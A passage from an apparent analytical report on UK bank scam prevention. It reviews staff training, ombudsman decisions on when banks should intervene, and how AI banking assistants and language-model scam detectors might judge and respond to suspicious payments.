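Pitts asked why the police would want cash in a kiosk, put the woman through to the bank's fraud department and the local police, and had her fetch her phone from the car. The scammer had been on the line for 40 minutes. The woman started to doubt him only then, and she was not completely sure until she went to a police station and officers told her there was no warrant. Pitts handled the conversation well, but it took 20 minutes and still required help from outside the bank.

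AARP tested the course in 2018 with 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions in 11 states. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared those who took it with a control group that did not, over the six months after the training. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reports these results:

| | Trained | Not trained |
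|---|---|---|
| Money saved in total | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Money saved per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Improvement in test scores | 133% | 33% |

Trained employees also reported more than four times as many suspected cases. The totals imply that about 1,040 employees took the course and about 775 did not, so the difference per employee (12 times) is smaller than the difference in total (16 times).

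A single case accounts for much of the gap. According to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*, one customer avoided losing $500,000, which is more than half of everything the trained group saved. Without that customer, the trained employees saved about $385 each, still between five and six times as much as the others.

Some of the remaining difference may come from record-keeping. The course teaches staff to report the scams they stop, and an untrained teller who talked a customer out of a withdrawal might never have recorded it. AARP designed the course and one of its directors co-wrote the study, so AARP had an interest in the result.

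The bigger problem for APP scams is that the training mostly covers a different type of fraud. A family member was the culprit in 70% of the cases where employees saved money, and AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* says that most of the course deals with perpetrators the victim knows. Learning to notice a nephew hovering at the counter may not prepare a teller to persuade a customer that the "fraud team" on her phone is fake. The trial is evidence that an hour of practice makes branch staff notice and report more exploitation, but it did not test staff on the phone or in a chat.

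AARP now estimates that BankSafe has saved $400 million. AARP says in a footnote that the estimate uses the average savings measured in the 2019 study, so the figure adds no new evidence that the course works.

### The code of practice that banks wrote down

The Protocol covers emergencies. In 2017, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, published PAS 17271, a voluntary code sponsored by NatWest that describes good practice more broadly. According to BSI's *Protecting customers from financial harm as a result of fraud*, the code applied to banks, building societies, credit card companies, credit unions and pension providers, and it covered payments that customers were deceived into authorising.

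The code asked firms to be "proactive" in reducing financial harm and to look for suspicious activity across all payment channels. Tenet Law's *The Banking Protocol and financial harm* reproduces its examples:

- multiple chequebooks
- a sudden increase in spending
- transfers to other accounts
- repeated attempts at a password
- logins from new devices or several places
- a sudden change in how the customer normally uses the account
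- a large withdrawal or payment
- one or more payments to a new payee
- activity that matches a known method of fraud or financial abuse.

When one of these appeared, the firm was to flag it on its system and notify the right member of staff. The code also gave guidance on recognising customers at risk, judging how serious the danger was, and supporting people who had already lost money.

The £8,000 payment fits at least three of the examples because it is large, goes to a new payee, and matches a known method of fraud.

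BSI withdrew the code in 2022, but the Financial Ombudsman Service still uses it, along with the FCA's rules and other material, to decide when a firm should have stepped in or involved its staff. In a late 2024 decision, the ombudsman called the code a starting point for the minimum standards of good industry practice and applied it to Revolut, which had never signed up to it. The code covered every payment channel, so a bank would find it hard to argue that payments made through an assistant are exempt.

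### Where trained staff fail

Bank staff still miss scams even when they have a procedure and a private room. In 2020, Cavaglieri complained that employees had too often overlooked out-of-character payments or asked the wrong questions. Three more recent ombudsman decisions show how this happens.

The first involves a cover story. In July 2024 a woman called Miss J took a fake online job that involved completing promotional tasks and paying deposits to keep earning commission. She moved money from Bank of Scotland to her own accounts at two other firms, and from there to the scammers. On 23 July the bank blocked a payment and asked her to visit a branch, as the extended Protocol recommends. When staff asked what the money was for, she said it was to help a family friend, as the scammer had taught her to say. The bank let the payment through, and she was still trying to send money six days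 later.

In decision DRN-5785028, the Financial Ombudsman Service accepted that Bank of Scotland could have made better enquiries. For example, staff might have asked why the victim was sending money for a friend to an account in her own name. But after listening to her calls with the fraud team, the ombudsman thought she would have kept giving coached answers whatever they asked, so the bank did not have to refund her. The ombudsman was judging how she would have answered questions that staff never asked, and could be wrong. Still, the decision suggests that the best time to learn the truth is before the scammer has coached the victim. If the customer with the £8,000 later tells a cashier that the money is for a kitchen, her earlier message to the assistant gives staff a reason to doubt her, provided they can see the message.

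Staff can also ask sensible questions that don't fit the scam the customer is facing. In April 2025 Ms T, who banked with NatWest International in Jersey, sent £1,075 as a deposit on a rental property. The bank held the payment and spoke to her the next day. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Decision* quotes parts of the call. The employee asked whether she had made the payment herself, what it was for, how she had received the account details and whether she had confirmed them with the account holder. She replied that they came from the landlord, and that she had a copy of the landlord's passport. The employee warned her that she would not get the money back if it turned out to be a scam. She said she wanted to go ahead, and the bank released the payment. Within a week she learned that the "landlord" had let the property to someone else and would not return her deposit.

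CIFO found the questions relevant and tailored, and rejected Ms T's complaint in March 2026. However, the questions were better suited to a different fraud, in which a criminal intercepts an invoice and changes the account number. Checking the details with the payee stops that fraud, but does not help when the payee is the criminal. Asking whether she had been inside the property, or how she knew that the payee owned it, would have tested the story she told. A UK bank could not safely copy the warning about refunds, because Ms T's account was in Jersey, outside the UK refund rules, and most UK victims do get their money back.

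Ms T's first complaint to the bank, before she discovered the fraud, was that its checks had delayed her payment. Employees who hear that complaint every day, mostly from customers making genuine payments, are tempted to hurry through the questions and release the money.

Even the police could not convince the third customer, Mr S, that he was being scammed. On 28 February 2025 his daughter told HSBC in Jersey that he was the victim of a romance scam but did not believe it, and that his payments carried the reference "Alice". The bank said it could add a note to the account, but he would have to report any fraud himself because she had not registered her power of attorney, the document that allowed her to manage his affairs. Four days later the bank's software flagged a £350 payment to "Alice". The bank cancelled it after he did not answer a message about it, but let later payments through.

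On 25 April, he said something in a branch that worried the staff. They blocked his accounts and arranged a meeting with him and the police, but he still did not accept that anyone had deceived him. By then he had lost £24,116, all but £450 of it after his daughter's call.

HSBC argued that it had a strict duty to follow his instructions and that its only evidence of a scam was a third party's suspicion. CIFO's *Ombudsman Final Decision*, issued in June 2026, rejected this argument because his denial was typical of a romance scam and HSBC had shown it could refuse his instructions by cancelling a payment. CIFO ordered the bank to refund every "Alice" payment from 1 March 2025, with interest.

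The officers met him after he had spent two months paying someone he trusted, so this case doesn't show that talking to victims is useless. HSBC had failed earlier by treating his daughter's call only as an instruction it could not accept, when it could also have used the information she gave. After the meeting, the bank unblocked his current account but rightly kept the block on his savings, which protected most of his money without needing his agreement.

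### What an assistant lacks unless the bank builds it in

Branch staff can do the following. An assistant can do the same only if the bank gives it the means, or a quick way to hand off to someone who has them.

- Call the police. The assistant would need a way to reach staff who can dial 999 at any hour. They would also have to find out where the customer is, since she may not be at the address on her account.
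- See who is standing beside her, or waiting outside in a van. An assistant can ask, but the scammer may be reading the screen or dictating her replies.
- Notice that she is shaking, or that she keeps glancing at her phone. Very little of this comes through in typed messages, although data from mobile networks might show that she is on a long call.
- Take her somewhere the scammer can't hear. An assistant can ask her to hang up, but it can't tell whether she has.
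- Keep the money where it is while they talk. The assistant needs a connection to the system that holds payments, covering her whole account.
- Show that they really work for the bank. The customer has at least opened the bank's own app to reach the assistant, and it would be more convincing if it could check whether any employee had phoned her.
- Bring in a second person whom she might believe, such as a fraud specialist or a police officer.
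- Listen to a worried relative. The bank would have to let the assistant record a warning about someone else's account and pass it to staff, without revealing anything about that account.
- Look after her the following week, with extra checks on her payments, advice, or a referral to social services. An assistant that treats each chat as new would greet her the next morning as if nothing had happened.

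## When the ombudsman expects a warning and when a conversation

Staff who suspect a scam have to decide on the spot how hard to question the customer. If the customer loses money and complains, the Financial Ombudsman Service decides whether the bank did enough. Its decisions suggest a rough scale of responses. At the bottom, the bank makes the payment without stepping in. In the middle, it asks automated questions and shows a written warning. Towards the top, a member of staff talks to the customer.

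The scale matters most where the refund rules don't apply, such as when the scammer persuades the customer to pay the £8,000 to a money transfer company by debit card. A refund will then probably depend on whether the bank should have stopped her.

### The fair and reasonable test

A complaint goes first to an investigator, who proposes an outcome. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision, which binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

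The ombudsman has to decide what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances. A rule in the FCA's Handbook, DISP 3.6.4R, lists what to take into account: the law and regulations, regulators' rules and guidance, codes of practice and, where appropriate, good industry practice. An ombudsman can therefore consider more than a court can. The judges in *Philipp* asked only whether Barclays had broken a legal duty, but an ombudsman can also ask whether a bank fell short of the Consumer Duty or of what competent banks were doing.

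Since 1 October 2026, the rule has stated explicitly that ombudsmen should judge a bank only by the standards in force at the time of the events. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) describes this as a clarification, because ombudsmen already worked that way. A complaint about a chat in December 2026 might not reach an ombudsman until 2028. Assistants may be much better by then, but the ombudsman will still apply the standards of December 2026.

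In scam cases, ombudsmen work through three questions:

1. Should the firm have recognised that the customer was at risk of fraud?
2. What response would have been proportionate to that risk?
3. Would that response, more likely than not, have prevented the loss?

Many complaints fail on the third question. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6299172* explains that a firm that wrongly failed to step in still owes nothing if the right intervention would not have revealed the scam. If the customer succeeds on all three questions, the ombudsman may reduce her refund if she was partly to blame.

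### Miss O's three payments

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5519982* concerns a safe account scam that took about £8,000 from a Revolut customer, Miss O, on 15 July 2024. A caller claiming to work for another firm where she had an account told her Revolut would soon be in touch. A second caller, posing as Revolut, told her to move her money to protect it. She made three card payments to a money transfer company and a pool club in Spain. She became suspicious when the caller said he couldn't issue the refund he had promised and would ring back.

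Revolut's contract helped her because it required more than Barclays' terms in *Philipp*, which only allowed the bank to refuse a suspicious payment. Revolut's terms said it *must* refuse or delay a payment if regulatory requirements "mean that we need to carry out further checks". The ombudsman treated the Consumer Duty as one of those requirements because it obliges firms to run adequate systems for detecting and preventing fraud. If the Duty required further checks on a payment, the contract therefore obliged Revolut to refuse or delay it.

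A firm would gain little by redrafting that term. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5505936*, a different ombudsman expected Revolut to make checks whatever its terms required. The ombudsman reasoned that a prompt payment need not be immediate, and that the normal next-day deadline leaves time for a few questions.

Miss O's first payment was for £3,801.99, an unusually large sum for her. The ombudsman thought Revolut should have asked what it was for and then shown a written warning that fitted her answers. One unusual payment did not justify more than that, because many similar payments are genuine and a firm's main duty is still to make them promptly.

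The second payment was her second large transaction in a short time, and the ombudsman thought a member of staff should have stepped in. The card networks' rules prevented Revolut from holding a card payment while it made enquiries, but it could decline the payment and direct her to its in-app chat. Revolut had shown her a tailored written warning at this stage, and she had carried on. That also answered the third question for the first payment, because a written warning that failed at the second payment would probably have failed at the first.

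The ombudsman expected a chat with staff to work better, whatever the scammer had told the customer to do. If she had told the truth, Revolut would have recognised the scam immediately. If the scammer had told her to lie, she would have wondered why a supposed Revolut employee wanted her to deceive a colleague, and this would have "broken the spell". Staff should then have told her, at least, that Revolut would never ask her to move money to a new account, that scammers can fake phone numbers, and that she was being scammed.

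Revolut had already recovered the second payment through chargeback, the card networks' process for reversing transactions, so it had to refund only the third, £1,701.99, with 8% interest a year. It did not have to refund the first payment of £3,801.99, because the only response it owed Miss O at that point would not have stopped her. The ombudsman did not reduce the refund for carelessness, because the deception was sophisticated and it was not unreasonable for her to believe it.

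### Why it matters whom the caller claims to be

The prediction about Miss O depends on her belief that she was already talking to Revolut, because an instruction to lie to Revolut would then have made little sense.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5890299*, a scammer posed as a different bank in May 2024 and told another Revolut customer, Mr A, to move his money into his Revolut account for safety. The scammer told him that he would then have to approve payments disguised as purchases, and that if Revolut held one up, he should say it was for a wedding.

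Mr A paid £6,389.90 to a travel agent and £3,000 to a money transfer service. When he tried to send £10,000 to an individual, Revolut declined the payment and asked him a series of automated questions. The list of reasons for the payment included moving money to a safe account, but he chose paying a friend or relative. He said the money was for a wedding, that he had paid this person before, and that nobody was telling him how to answer.

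Revolut directed Mr A to its chat but never discussed the payment with him, because it had already declined it. The ombudsman criticised this but doubted that a conversation would have helped. Mr A still believed he was protecting his money with the other bank's help, and a travel agent and a money transfer were plausible expenses for a wedding.

He then authorised a payment of £11,862.41 to an online retailer. By now money was arriving in the account and leaving soon afterwards, a typical sign of a safe account scam. The wedding was also a less convincing explanation for this payment. The ombudsman thought an employee asking open and probing questions would have uncovered the truth, and ordered Revolut to refund all of it.

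The customer with the £8,000 is closer to Miss O, because her caller claims to be from her own bank's fraud team. An assistant could therefore tell her early on that nobody who works for the bank would ask her to mislead it. That might help even if she has not lied yet, because the caller may be about to ask her to.

### Coached answers and fake warnings

But Miss O's ombudsman may have been too confident. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5163915*, Miss L also thought she was talking to Revolut and still gave it false answers.

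On 30 September 2024, callers posing in turn as three firms persuaded Miss L to gather £10,117.83 in her Revolut account and send it on through a money transfer service. Revolut declined her second card payment and showed her a series of questions and warnings. When she asked the scammer about the warnings, he told her not to worry because he was sending them himself. He had her read each question aloud and told her which answer to choose.

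The warnings were specific. Revolut told her that if someone was guiding her through the process, it was likely to be a scam, and asked whether anyone was telling her what to select. It also explained that fraudsters claim an account is unsafe and tell its owner to move the money, and asked whether anyone had told her this. She answered no to both questions. Revolut unblocked her card, and the £1,989 payment went through.

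The ombudsman thought this was enough for the second payment. The third attempt came 16 minutes after the first payment, was for almost the same amount, and followed several declined attempts and a frozen card. The ombudsman said Revolut should have spoken to her "in person" at that point, for example through its in-app chat.

The ombudsman reasoned that Miss L had never set out to deceive anyone. She believed the new account was hers, and she could tap the answers she heard without thinking about them. Talking to someone at Revolut would have made her consider the questions in real time and answer for herself. Revolut had no evidence that she would have lied to a member of staff, because none had questioned her.

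This is plausible but hard to test. A scammer who can dictate answers to a questionnaire can also dictate replies in a chat with an employee or an assistant. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6103812* (2026), the ombudsman concluded that human intervention would have failed for this reason. The customer had been sharing Revolut's questions with the scammer, who answered them for him, and he would probably have done so again.

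Miss L recovered only half of her losses from the third payment onwards, about £3,060 of £6,120, because she carried on after reading a warning that described her situation. Miss O also carried on after a tailored warning, but her ombudsman deducted nothing.

### When a better intervention would have changed nothing

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5989578*, the disputed payment was also £8,000, but the customer, Mrs B, got nothing back. She had responded to an investment advert with a celebrity endorsement and let the scammer control her devices remotely. She moved money from Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) to an account in her own name elsewhere, and it went from there to the scammers.

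Her first three payments were in line with her normal spending, and the ombudsman did not expect RBS to react. The £8,000 payment on 4 September 2024 was different because her spending had risen sharply over a short period. The ombudsman thought that by then RBS should have had automated questions to narrow down the type of scam, followed by a warning about that type. RBS did not need to call her.

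But RBS had done more than that two weeks earlier, when it stopped another payment and had her phone the bank. The ombudsman listened to the recording and found that staff had asked open, probing questions and she had given inaccurate answers. In July, another payment firm had told her she might be the victim of a scam, and she had gone ahead anyway. The ombudsman saw no reason to think a questionnaire in September would have worked after the August conversation had failed.

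The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5777407* reaches the same result for payments in June and July 2022, before the Consumer Duty took effect. A Bank of Scotland customer was sending just under £9,000 to a cryptocurrency platform. Fraud staff phoned him twice. They told him that the bank had detected remote access software on his computer, explained how scammers use it, and warned him about supposed brokers who take people's money. He said nobody was helping him, and he carried on. The ombudsman thought that the bank had done enough and that a stronger warning would not have stopped him.

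Even when a bank successfully blocks a payment, the customer may still lose the money. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5542720* describes a man who sent £35,002 from Revolut to an investment scam in January 2024. Staff questioned him by chat about two of the payments. He said he was paying for services he had already received. When they asked for an invoice, he replied that he and the seller trusted each other and the invoice would follow.

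On 31 January, Revolut learned that another customer had lost money in a similar way. It told him that his next payment was very likely part of a scam and asked for evidence that the payment was genuine. When he had none, it restricted his account. The next day he opened an account at another bank, and he sent the scammers £20,000 over two days even though that bank intervened three times.

The ombudsman thought Revolut's staff should have questioned the customer about two further payments, but that he would have persuaded them to allow the payments. Questions should be suitable, "and not an interrogation", and Revolut had no reason to demand proof before the other customer's report. It therefore owed him nothing. An assistant that persuades a customer only that *this* bank won't make her payment may have the same result. It needs to persuade her that the caller is a criminal and tell her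 that he will probably suggest another bank next.

Ombudsmen thought a conversation would have saved three victims, Miss O, Miss L and Mr A, all of whom were in safe account scams. They were frightened, had known the scammer for about an hour and expected no profit. Ombudsmen thought nothing would have saved the other three, who were investors and had dealt with their scammers for weeks. Six decisions are not a representative sample, but they fit the idea that a frightened customer will welcome the truth more readily than one who expects to get rich.

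These predictions also give banks a reason to ask good questions. RBS won because it had a recording of Mrs B giving false answers, while Revolut lost part of Miss L's case because nobody from the bank had spoken to her. Good questions may stop the scam, and if they don't, the bank has evidence that little else would have worked.

### The scale of responses

The table arranges the interventions in these decisions from weakest to strongest.

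| Response | Where it was proportionate, or fell short | Would it have stopped the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Enough for Miss L's first payment of £1,990, in line with her usual spending (DRN-5163915) | Not relevant |
| Basic warning, such as asking whether the customer trusts the payee | Too little for £10,000 to a new payee, shortly after a cryptocurrency payment (DRN-5505936) | It did not |
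| Automated questions, then a written warning that fits the answers | Enough for Miss O's first payment of £3,801.99 (DRN-5519982), Miss L's second of £1,989, and Mrs B's £8,000 (DRN-5989578). Also the right response to the £10,000 above. | Yes for the £10,000, no for the others |
| Human intervention, by phone or staff chat | Due for Miss O's second payment, Miss L's third, and Mr A's £11,862.41 (DRN-5890299) | Yes for all three |
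| Block unless the customer can prove the payment is genuine | Justified once another victim had reported a similar payment (DRN-5542720) | It stopped that payment, but he paid through another bank |

Mr M's £10,000 payment shows why the middle step is worth having. He had fallen for a cryptocurrency scam in June 2024, and Revolut only asked whether he trusted the payee. The ombudsman saw no sign that anyone had coached him and thought he would have answered questions honestly. A warning about celebrity endorsements, remote access software and implausible returns would then have matched his own experience. He got back only half his losses from that payment onwards because he should have been suspicious when an investment of £1,250 appeared to grow to £32,000 in six days.

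The ombudsman usually expected a stronger response because of the pattern around a payment: several similar payments within minutes, money passing straight through the account, or an earlier payment that the firm had declined. The amount alone does not determine the response. Miss L's £1,989.99 called for a conversation, but Mr M's £10,000 called only for automated questions and a warning.

Financial Ombudsman Service cases from 2026 follow the same approach. In *DRN 6141024*, an investigator thought Santander should have shown a tailored automated warning for a £5,000 payment to a cryptocurrency wallet and blocked the next payment, for £9,900. In *DRN 6138345*, the ombudsman expected Revolut to discuss a substantial payment to a cryptocurrency exchange with the customer. In *DRN 6190711*, the investigator found that a customer with a fake job offer had not been coached. A later warning from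 Santander worked, so an earlier one probably would have too.

### How far a bank can rely on the scale

An ombudsman's decision does not bind later ones. Each depends on its own facts, and two ombudsmen can weigh similar facts differently, as the deductions for Miss O and Miss L suggest. The reasoning can also contain mistakes. A footnote in DRN-5542720 places the events before the Consumer Duty came into force, but they took place in January 2024, six months after it did. A bank can use the decisions to predict what an ombudsman will expect, but following them does not guarantee a result.

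In practice, firms treat ombudsman decisions almost as rules, and the government objects to this. A minister told the House of Lords that "in a small but significant minority of cases" the decisions in effect set minimum standards for firms, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 contributions to the Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] 2026-27*. HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) aims to stop the service acting as a "quasi-regulator".

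The bill would change the fair and reasonable test to give more weight to whether a firm met its obligations under FCA rules. It was still before the House of Commons on 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The Financial Ombudsman Service had proposed dropping "good industry practice" from the test. Firms mostly supported this, but consumer groups feared it would leave ombudsmen less able to respond to new kinds of fraud. The service has kept the phrase while Parliament considers the bill.

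Without that phrase, an ombudsman could rely less on what other banks' assistants do. The Consumer Duty would still require adequate systems to detect and prevent scams, so the dispute might then be about what "adequate" means. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *HM Treasury responds to the Financial Ombudsman Service reform consultation* (2026) lists how the new test will interact with the Duty among the questions the reforms leave unresolved.

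### Where an assistant's conversation falls

The ombudsman does not appear to have judged an AI assistant's conversation with a scam victim in any decision from 2026. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review in February that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI, even though about three-quarters of UK firms were using it. Miss O's decision came about a year after her payments and Mr A's about a year and a half after his, so the first decisions about assistants may not appear until 2027 or later.

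Under the existing decisions, an assistant falls somewhere between automated questions and human intervention. It can ask open questions, follow up an odd answer and tell the customer plainly that she is being scammed, which is much of what ombudsmen hope for from a conversation. She has to describe the payment in her own words, which takes more thought than tapping "no". Typing does not disqualify the assistant, since in DRN-5542720 the ombudsman accepted chat with staff as human intervention because Revolut was a digital service.

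But that chat was with an employee, and Miss L's ombudsman wanted her to engage with "another person". The ombudsman also criticised how Revolut responded when she reported the scam through its chat. She had lost her savings and was asking reasonable questions, but she received numerous templated replies that did not answer them. It did not seem to the ombudsman that she was ever dealing with a real person, and Revolut had to pay her £150 for the added distress. The decision does not establish whether software or staff sent the replies.

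A scammer can also explain away an assistant more easily than an employee. The man who told Miss L that he was sending Revolut's warnings could tell his next victim that he controls the chatbot. He would find it harder to claim control of an employee who phones the victim or meets them in a branch.

For now, a bank would be safest treating its assistant as a better form of automated questioning and bringing in staff wherever the ombudsmen's decisions call for human intervention. The case for treating it as more than that rests on why the ombudsmen valued conversation: it makes the customer think and lets the firm give a clear answer. If a bank could show that customers are as honest with its assistant as with its staff, and as likely to stop, an ombudsman would have less reason to insist on a person.

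The customer's £8,000 payment alone would probably call for automated questions and a tailored warning, as Mrs B's did. But those questions are meant to uncover a story like the one this customer has already told. In both Miss O's and Miss L's cases, the ombudsman wrote that Revolut would have recognised the scam immediately if the customer had said she was moving money to protect it. The assistant should therefore give its plain warning at once and hand this customer over to staff before any money leaves.

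Her message would also make a complaint harder for the bank to defend. RBS could point to a customer who had misled everyone who questioned her, but this bank would have to explain why someone who volunteered the truth would have ignored a clear answer.

The three questions become harder to apply if the customer's own AI agent is talking to the bank's assistant. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the FCA to clarify how firms should handle disputes of this kind, and what records and access to a human they should provide. An ombudsman can ask whether a warning would have broken a scammer's hold on Miss O, but the warning could not have persuaded her if her agent had never passed it on.

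## How an assistant recognises a scam and whether customers listen

An ombudsman deciding a scam complaint has to judge whether a better conversation would have saved the customer's money. If the customer was talking to an AI assistant, that depends on whether the assistant would have recognised the scam and whether the customer would then have believed the assistant rather than the scammer. Researchers have tested how well language models recognise scams many times since 2025. They know much less about whether customers listen to the warnings, because it would be unethical to put volunteers through a real scam to find out.

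### From her message to a decision

An assistant can use the customer's words, the payment details and her account history. For the £8,000 payment, these would include her remark about the fraud team, the fact that she has never paid this payee, and whether she has ever sent this much before. Ordinary payment software can't do much with the remark because it works with numbers and categories, but a language model can convert the remark into that form. From her message, it might record that the caller claims to be the bank, that he wants the money in a new account, and that the bank doesn't yet know whether he is still on the line.

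Next, the assistant asks for any missing information. A useful question is one that a victim and an ordinary customer would answer differently, such as "Who gave you these account details?" A victim may say that the caller read them out.

The assistant estimates how likely a scam is, tells the customer, and either allows the payment, holds it or transfers the customer to staff. Each step can fail even if the others work. For example, the assistant might identify the scam but send a weak warning, or the payment software might release the money despite a good warning.

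Google built part of such a system for Google Pay in India. *CASE* (Jaipuria, Gatto and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model interviews a customer who has reported a fraud while a second checks each of the customer's messages for content that breaks Google's policies. The interviewer may not promise a refund or give financial advice, and it must stop when the customer wants to. Another model later reads the transcript and records in a fixed form whether a scam took place, what kind it was and where the scammer first made contact. Google's fraud software can use the form like any other data.

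In more than 45% of sessions, customers answered at least three questions. In a sample of 3,000 live conversations, the form matched human reviewers' judgments 83.8% of the time on whether there had been a scam and 75.1% of the time on its type. Jaipuria and colleagues project that the extra information will raise the share of scams Google detects by 21%. But these customers already suspected fraud and had good reason to explain it. A bank's assistant has to get the same information, before the payment is confirmed, from someone who thinks she is protecting her savings.

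### What Starling's assistant does

Starling, an app-based UK bank with five million customers, has added scam checks in stages. The first, announced in *Starling launches UK-first AI tool to combat scams* (Starling Bank, 2025), lets customers upload pictures of an online advert or screenshots of messages asking for money. Google's Gemini models interpret the image and text, and Starling's own systems then assess the risk. If a customer wants to buy a second-hand bike, the tool might flag a price that is too good to be true or account details that don't match the seller's, but the customer decides whether to go ahead.

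In March 2026 Starling launched an assistant that can carry out tasks such as setting up transfers to savings and organising bill payments. According to Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026), customers can ask it about their past payments to a payee, so it can use account history as well as what they type. A customer who writes "I think I've been scammed" gets information on how the bank can help.

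Starling Bank added scam checks to its assistant in June, and they now cover more than ten types of fraud. The bank's *New AI feature detects romance scammers, investment heists and deepfake phishing attempts* (2026) gives the example of a customer whose new partner wants £3,000 for a plane ticket. The assistant asks why the partner can't pay for it, where they met and how long they have been together. It then advises whether this is likely to be a scam and suggests a call with the support team.

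These questions are well chosen because they test the story behind the payment, and the landlord scam in Jersey showed that this is more useful than checking account details. But Starling doesn't mention holding the payment. Unless its payment software intervenes separately, a customer who rejects the advice can presumably still send the £3,000. Customers also have to opt in to the assistant and ask it about the payment, and someone following a caller's instructions may go straight to the payment screen.

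Starling added more in August. Its assistant for businesses can flag a suspicious invoice and advise the owner to contact the supplier directly if the payment details have changed, according to Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026). In Starling Bank's *Starling to release weekly ‘smart tools’ that supercharge money management* (2026), the bank also promised a tool that helps customers turn on fraud controls, including a Call Status Indicator. Such a control could help the customer with the £8,000 more than any warning if it showed her in the app that the bank was not calling her.

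The only result in the announcements is for the image checker. Starling Bank reports that the tool increased the rate at which customers cancel marketplace payments by 300%, and Plenitude Consulting's *Starling Launches AI Tool to Combat Scams* (2025) attributes this figure to testing. A 300% rise means the rate quadrupled, but Starling doesn't give the starting rate, so it could have gone from 0.1% to 0.4% or from 10% to 40%. Starling also doesn't disclose how many of the cancelled payments were scams, and cancellations would also rise if the tool scared buyers away from honest sellers. Starling gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the assistant's conversations.

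### Why one remark can outweigh the payment data

Scams are rare among payments, so even a good filter mostly flags honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 payment in 5,000 is a scam, and that a bank's filter flags 90% of scams and 1% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments:

- 200 are scams, and the filter flags 180 of them
- 999,800 are genuine, and the filter flags 9,998 of them.

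Of 10,178 flagged payments, 180 are scams, or about 1.8%. A flagged payment is nearly 90 times more likely to be a scam than a payment chosen at random, but more than 98% of flagged customers are making genuine payments.

Now suppose that a customer whose payment the filter has flagged also mentions the fraud team and the safe account. Perhaps 1 scam victim in 50 would volunteer this, and 1 genuine customer in 25,000 might write something that looks the same, such as a clumsy description of a savings account. The remark is then 500 times likelier in a scam. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability with new evidence, the bank multiplies the odds by that number:

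180 to 9,998 × 500 = 90,000 to 9,998

With the filter's flag, the remark puts the odds of a scam at about 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. Without the flag, the same remark would raise the chance from 1 in 5,000 to only about 9%. A bank whose assistant and payment software don't share information therefore loses most of the benefit of having both.

The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the filter flagged her partly because she was on a long phone call, and her remark also shows that she is on a call, the evidence overlaps and the true figure is below 90%. But 500 is probably too low for a remark as explicit as hers, because hardly anyone making a genuine payment would have reason to write it.

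### When stepping in is worth the delay

Knowing the chance of a scam doesn't settle what to do about it. If the payment is a scam, stepping in saves the loss, but only if the customer actually stops. If the payment is genuine, stepping in causes a delay for nothing. On average, then, an intervention is worthwhile when:

chance of a scam × loss × chance of stopping it > chance of a genuine payment × cost of the delay

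The table applies this rule to the £8,000 payment before and after her remark. The success rates and costs are invented too.

| Intervention | Chance of stopping a scam | Cost if genuine | At 1.8%: expected saving and cost | At 90%: expected saving and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored message | 10% | 50p | £14 and 49p | £720 and 5p |
| Call from staff | 50% | £15 | £71 and £15 | £3,600 and £1.50 |
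| Hold until she visits a branch | 70% | £200 | £99 and £196 | £5,040 and £20 |

If the bank has only the filter's evidence, it should message and phone her, but a long hold would do more harm than good. After the remark, the hold is easily the best choice. The right response also depends on the size of the payment. For a £670 purchase with a 1.8% chance of being a scam, a staff call would save about £6 on average and cost £15, so the bank should leave that payment to the assistant.

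Under this rule, holding a payment is worthwhile once the chance of a scam passes about 3.4%. If the chance starts at 1.8%, a single answer that is twice as likely from a victim as from an ordinary customer is enough to raise it above that threshold. Asking takes almost no effort, so the assistant should ask before the bank decides whether to pay or hold.

Two of the quantities are easy to get wrong. A bank that counted only its own half of the refund, £3,950, would not act until the odds of a scam were about twice as high, although the Consumer Duty is concerned with harm to the customer. The chance of stopping a scam has to mean the chance that the customer keeps her money. The case of the Revolut customer who opened an account elsewhere the next day and paid from there therefore counts as a failure, even though Revolut's block worked. The bank also needs legal grounds for the hold, which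 this calculation doesn't provide.

### How well language models recognise scams

Most tests give a model the scammer's own messages, but a bank's assistant usually has only the customer's description of them, unless the customer uploads screenshots, as Starling allows.

Recent systems are very accurate when they can read the whole conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of a conversation and rechecks it every few messages, more often as the threat grows. The detector caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations (2.7%). It caught all 83 real romance scams it was tested on, typically by the sixth message, in conversations with a median length of 469 messages.

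That false-alarm rate would still be a problem at a bank. If 1 conversation in 5,000 involved a scam, fewer than 1 in 100 of the detector's alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate might also be higher in practice, because most of the harmless conversations were everyday dialogue, and Adnan and colleagues wrote only 15 to resemble scams.

Single messages are harder to judge. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, gave nine older models 2,742 real posts and messages to sort into scam, clean or uncertain. The two best were right about 65% of the time. The researchers had labelled 802 items "uncertain" because even experts couldn't decide without knowing more, such as who had sent the message. An assistant that lacks such details can ask the customer for them.

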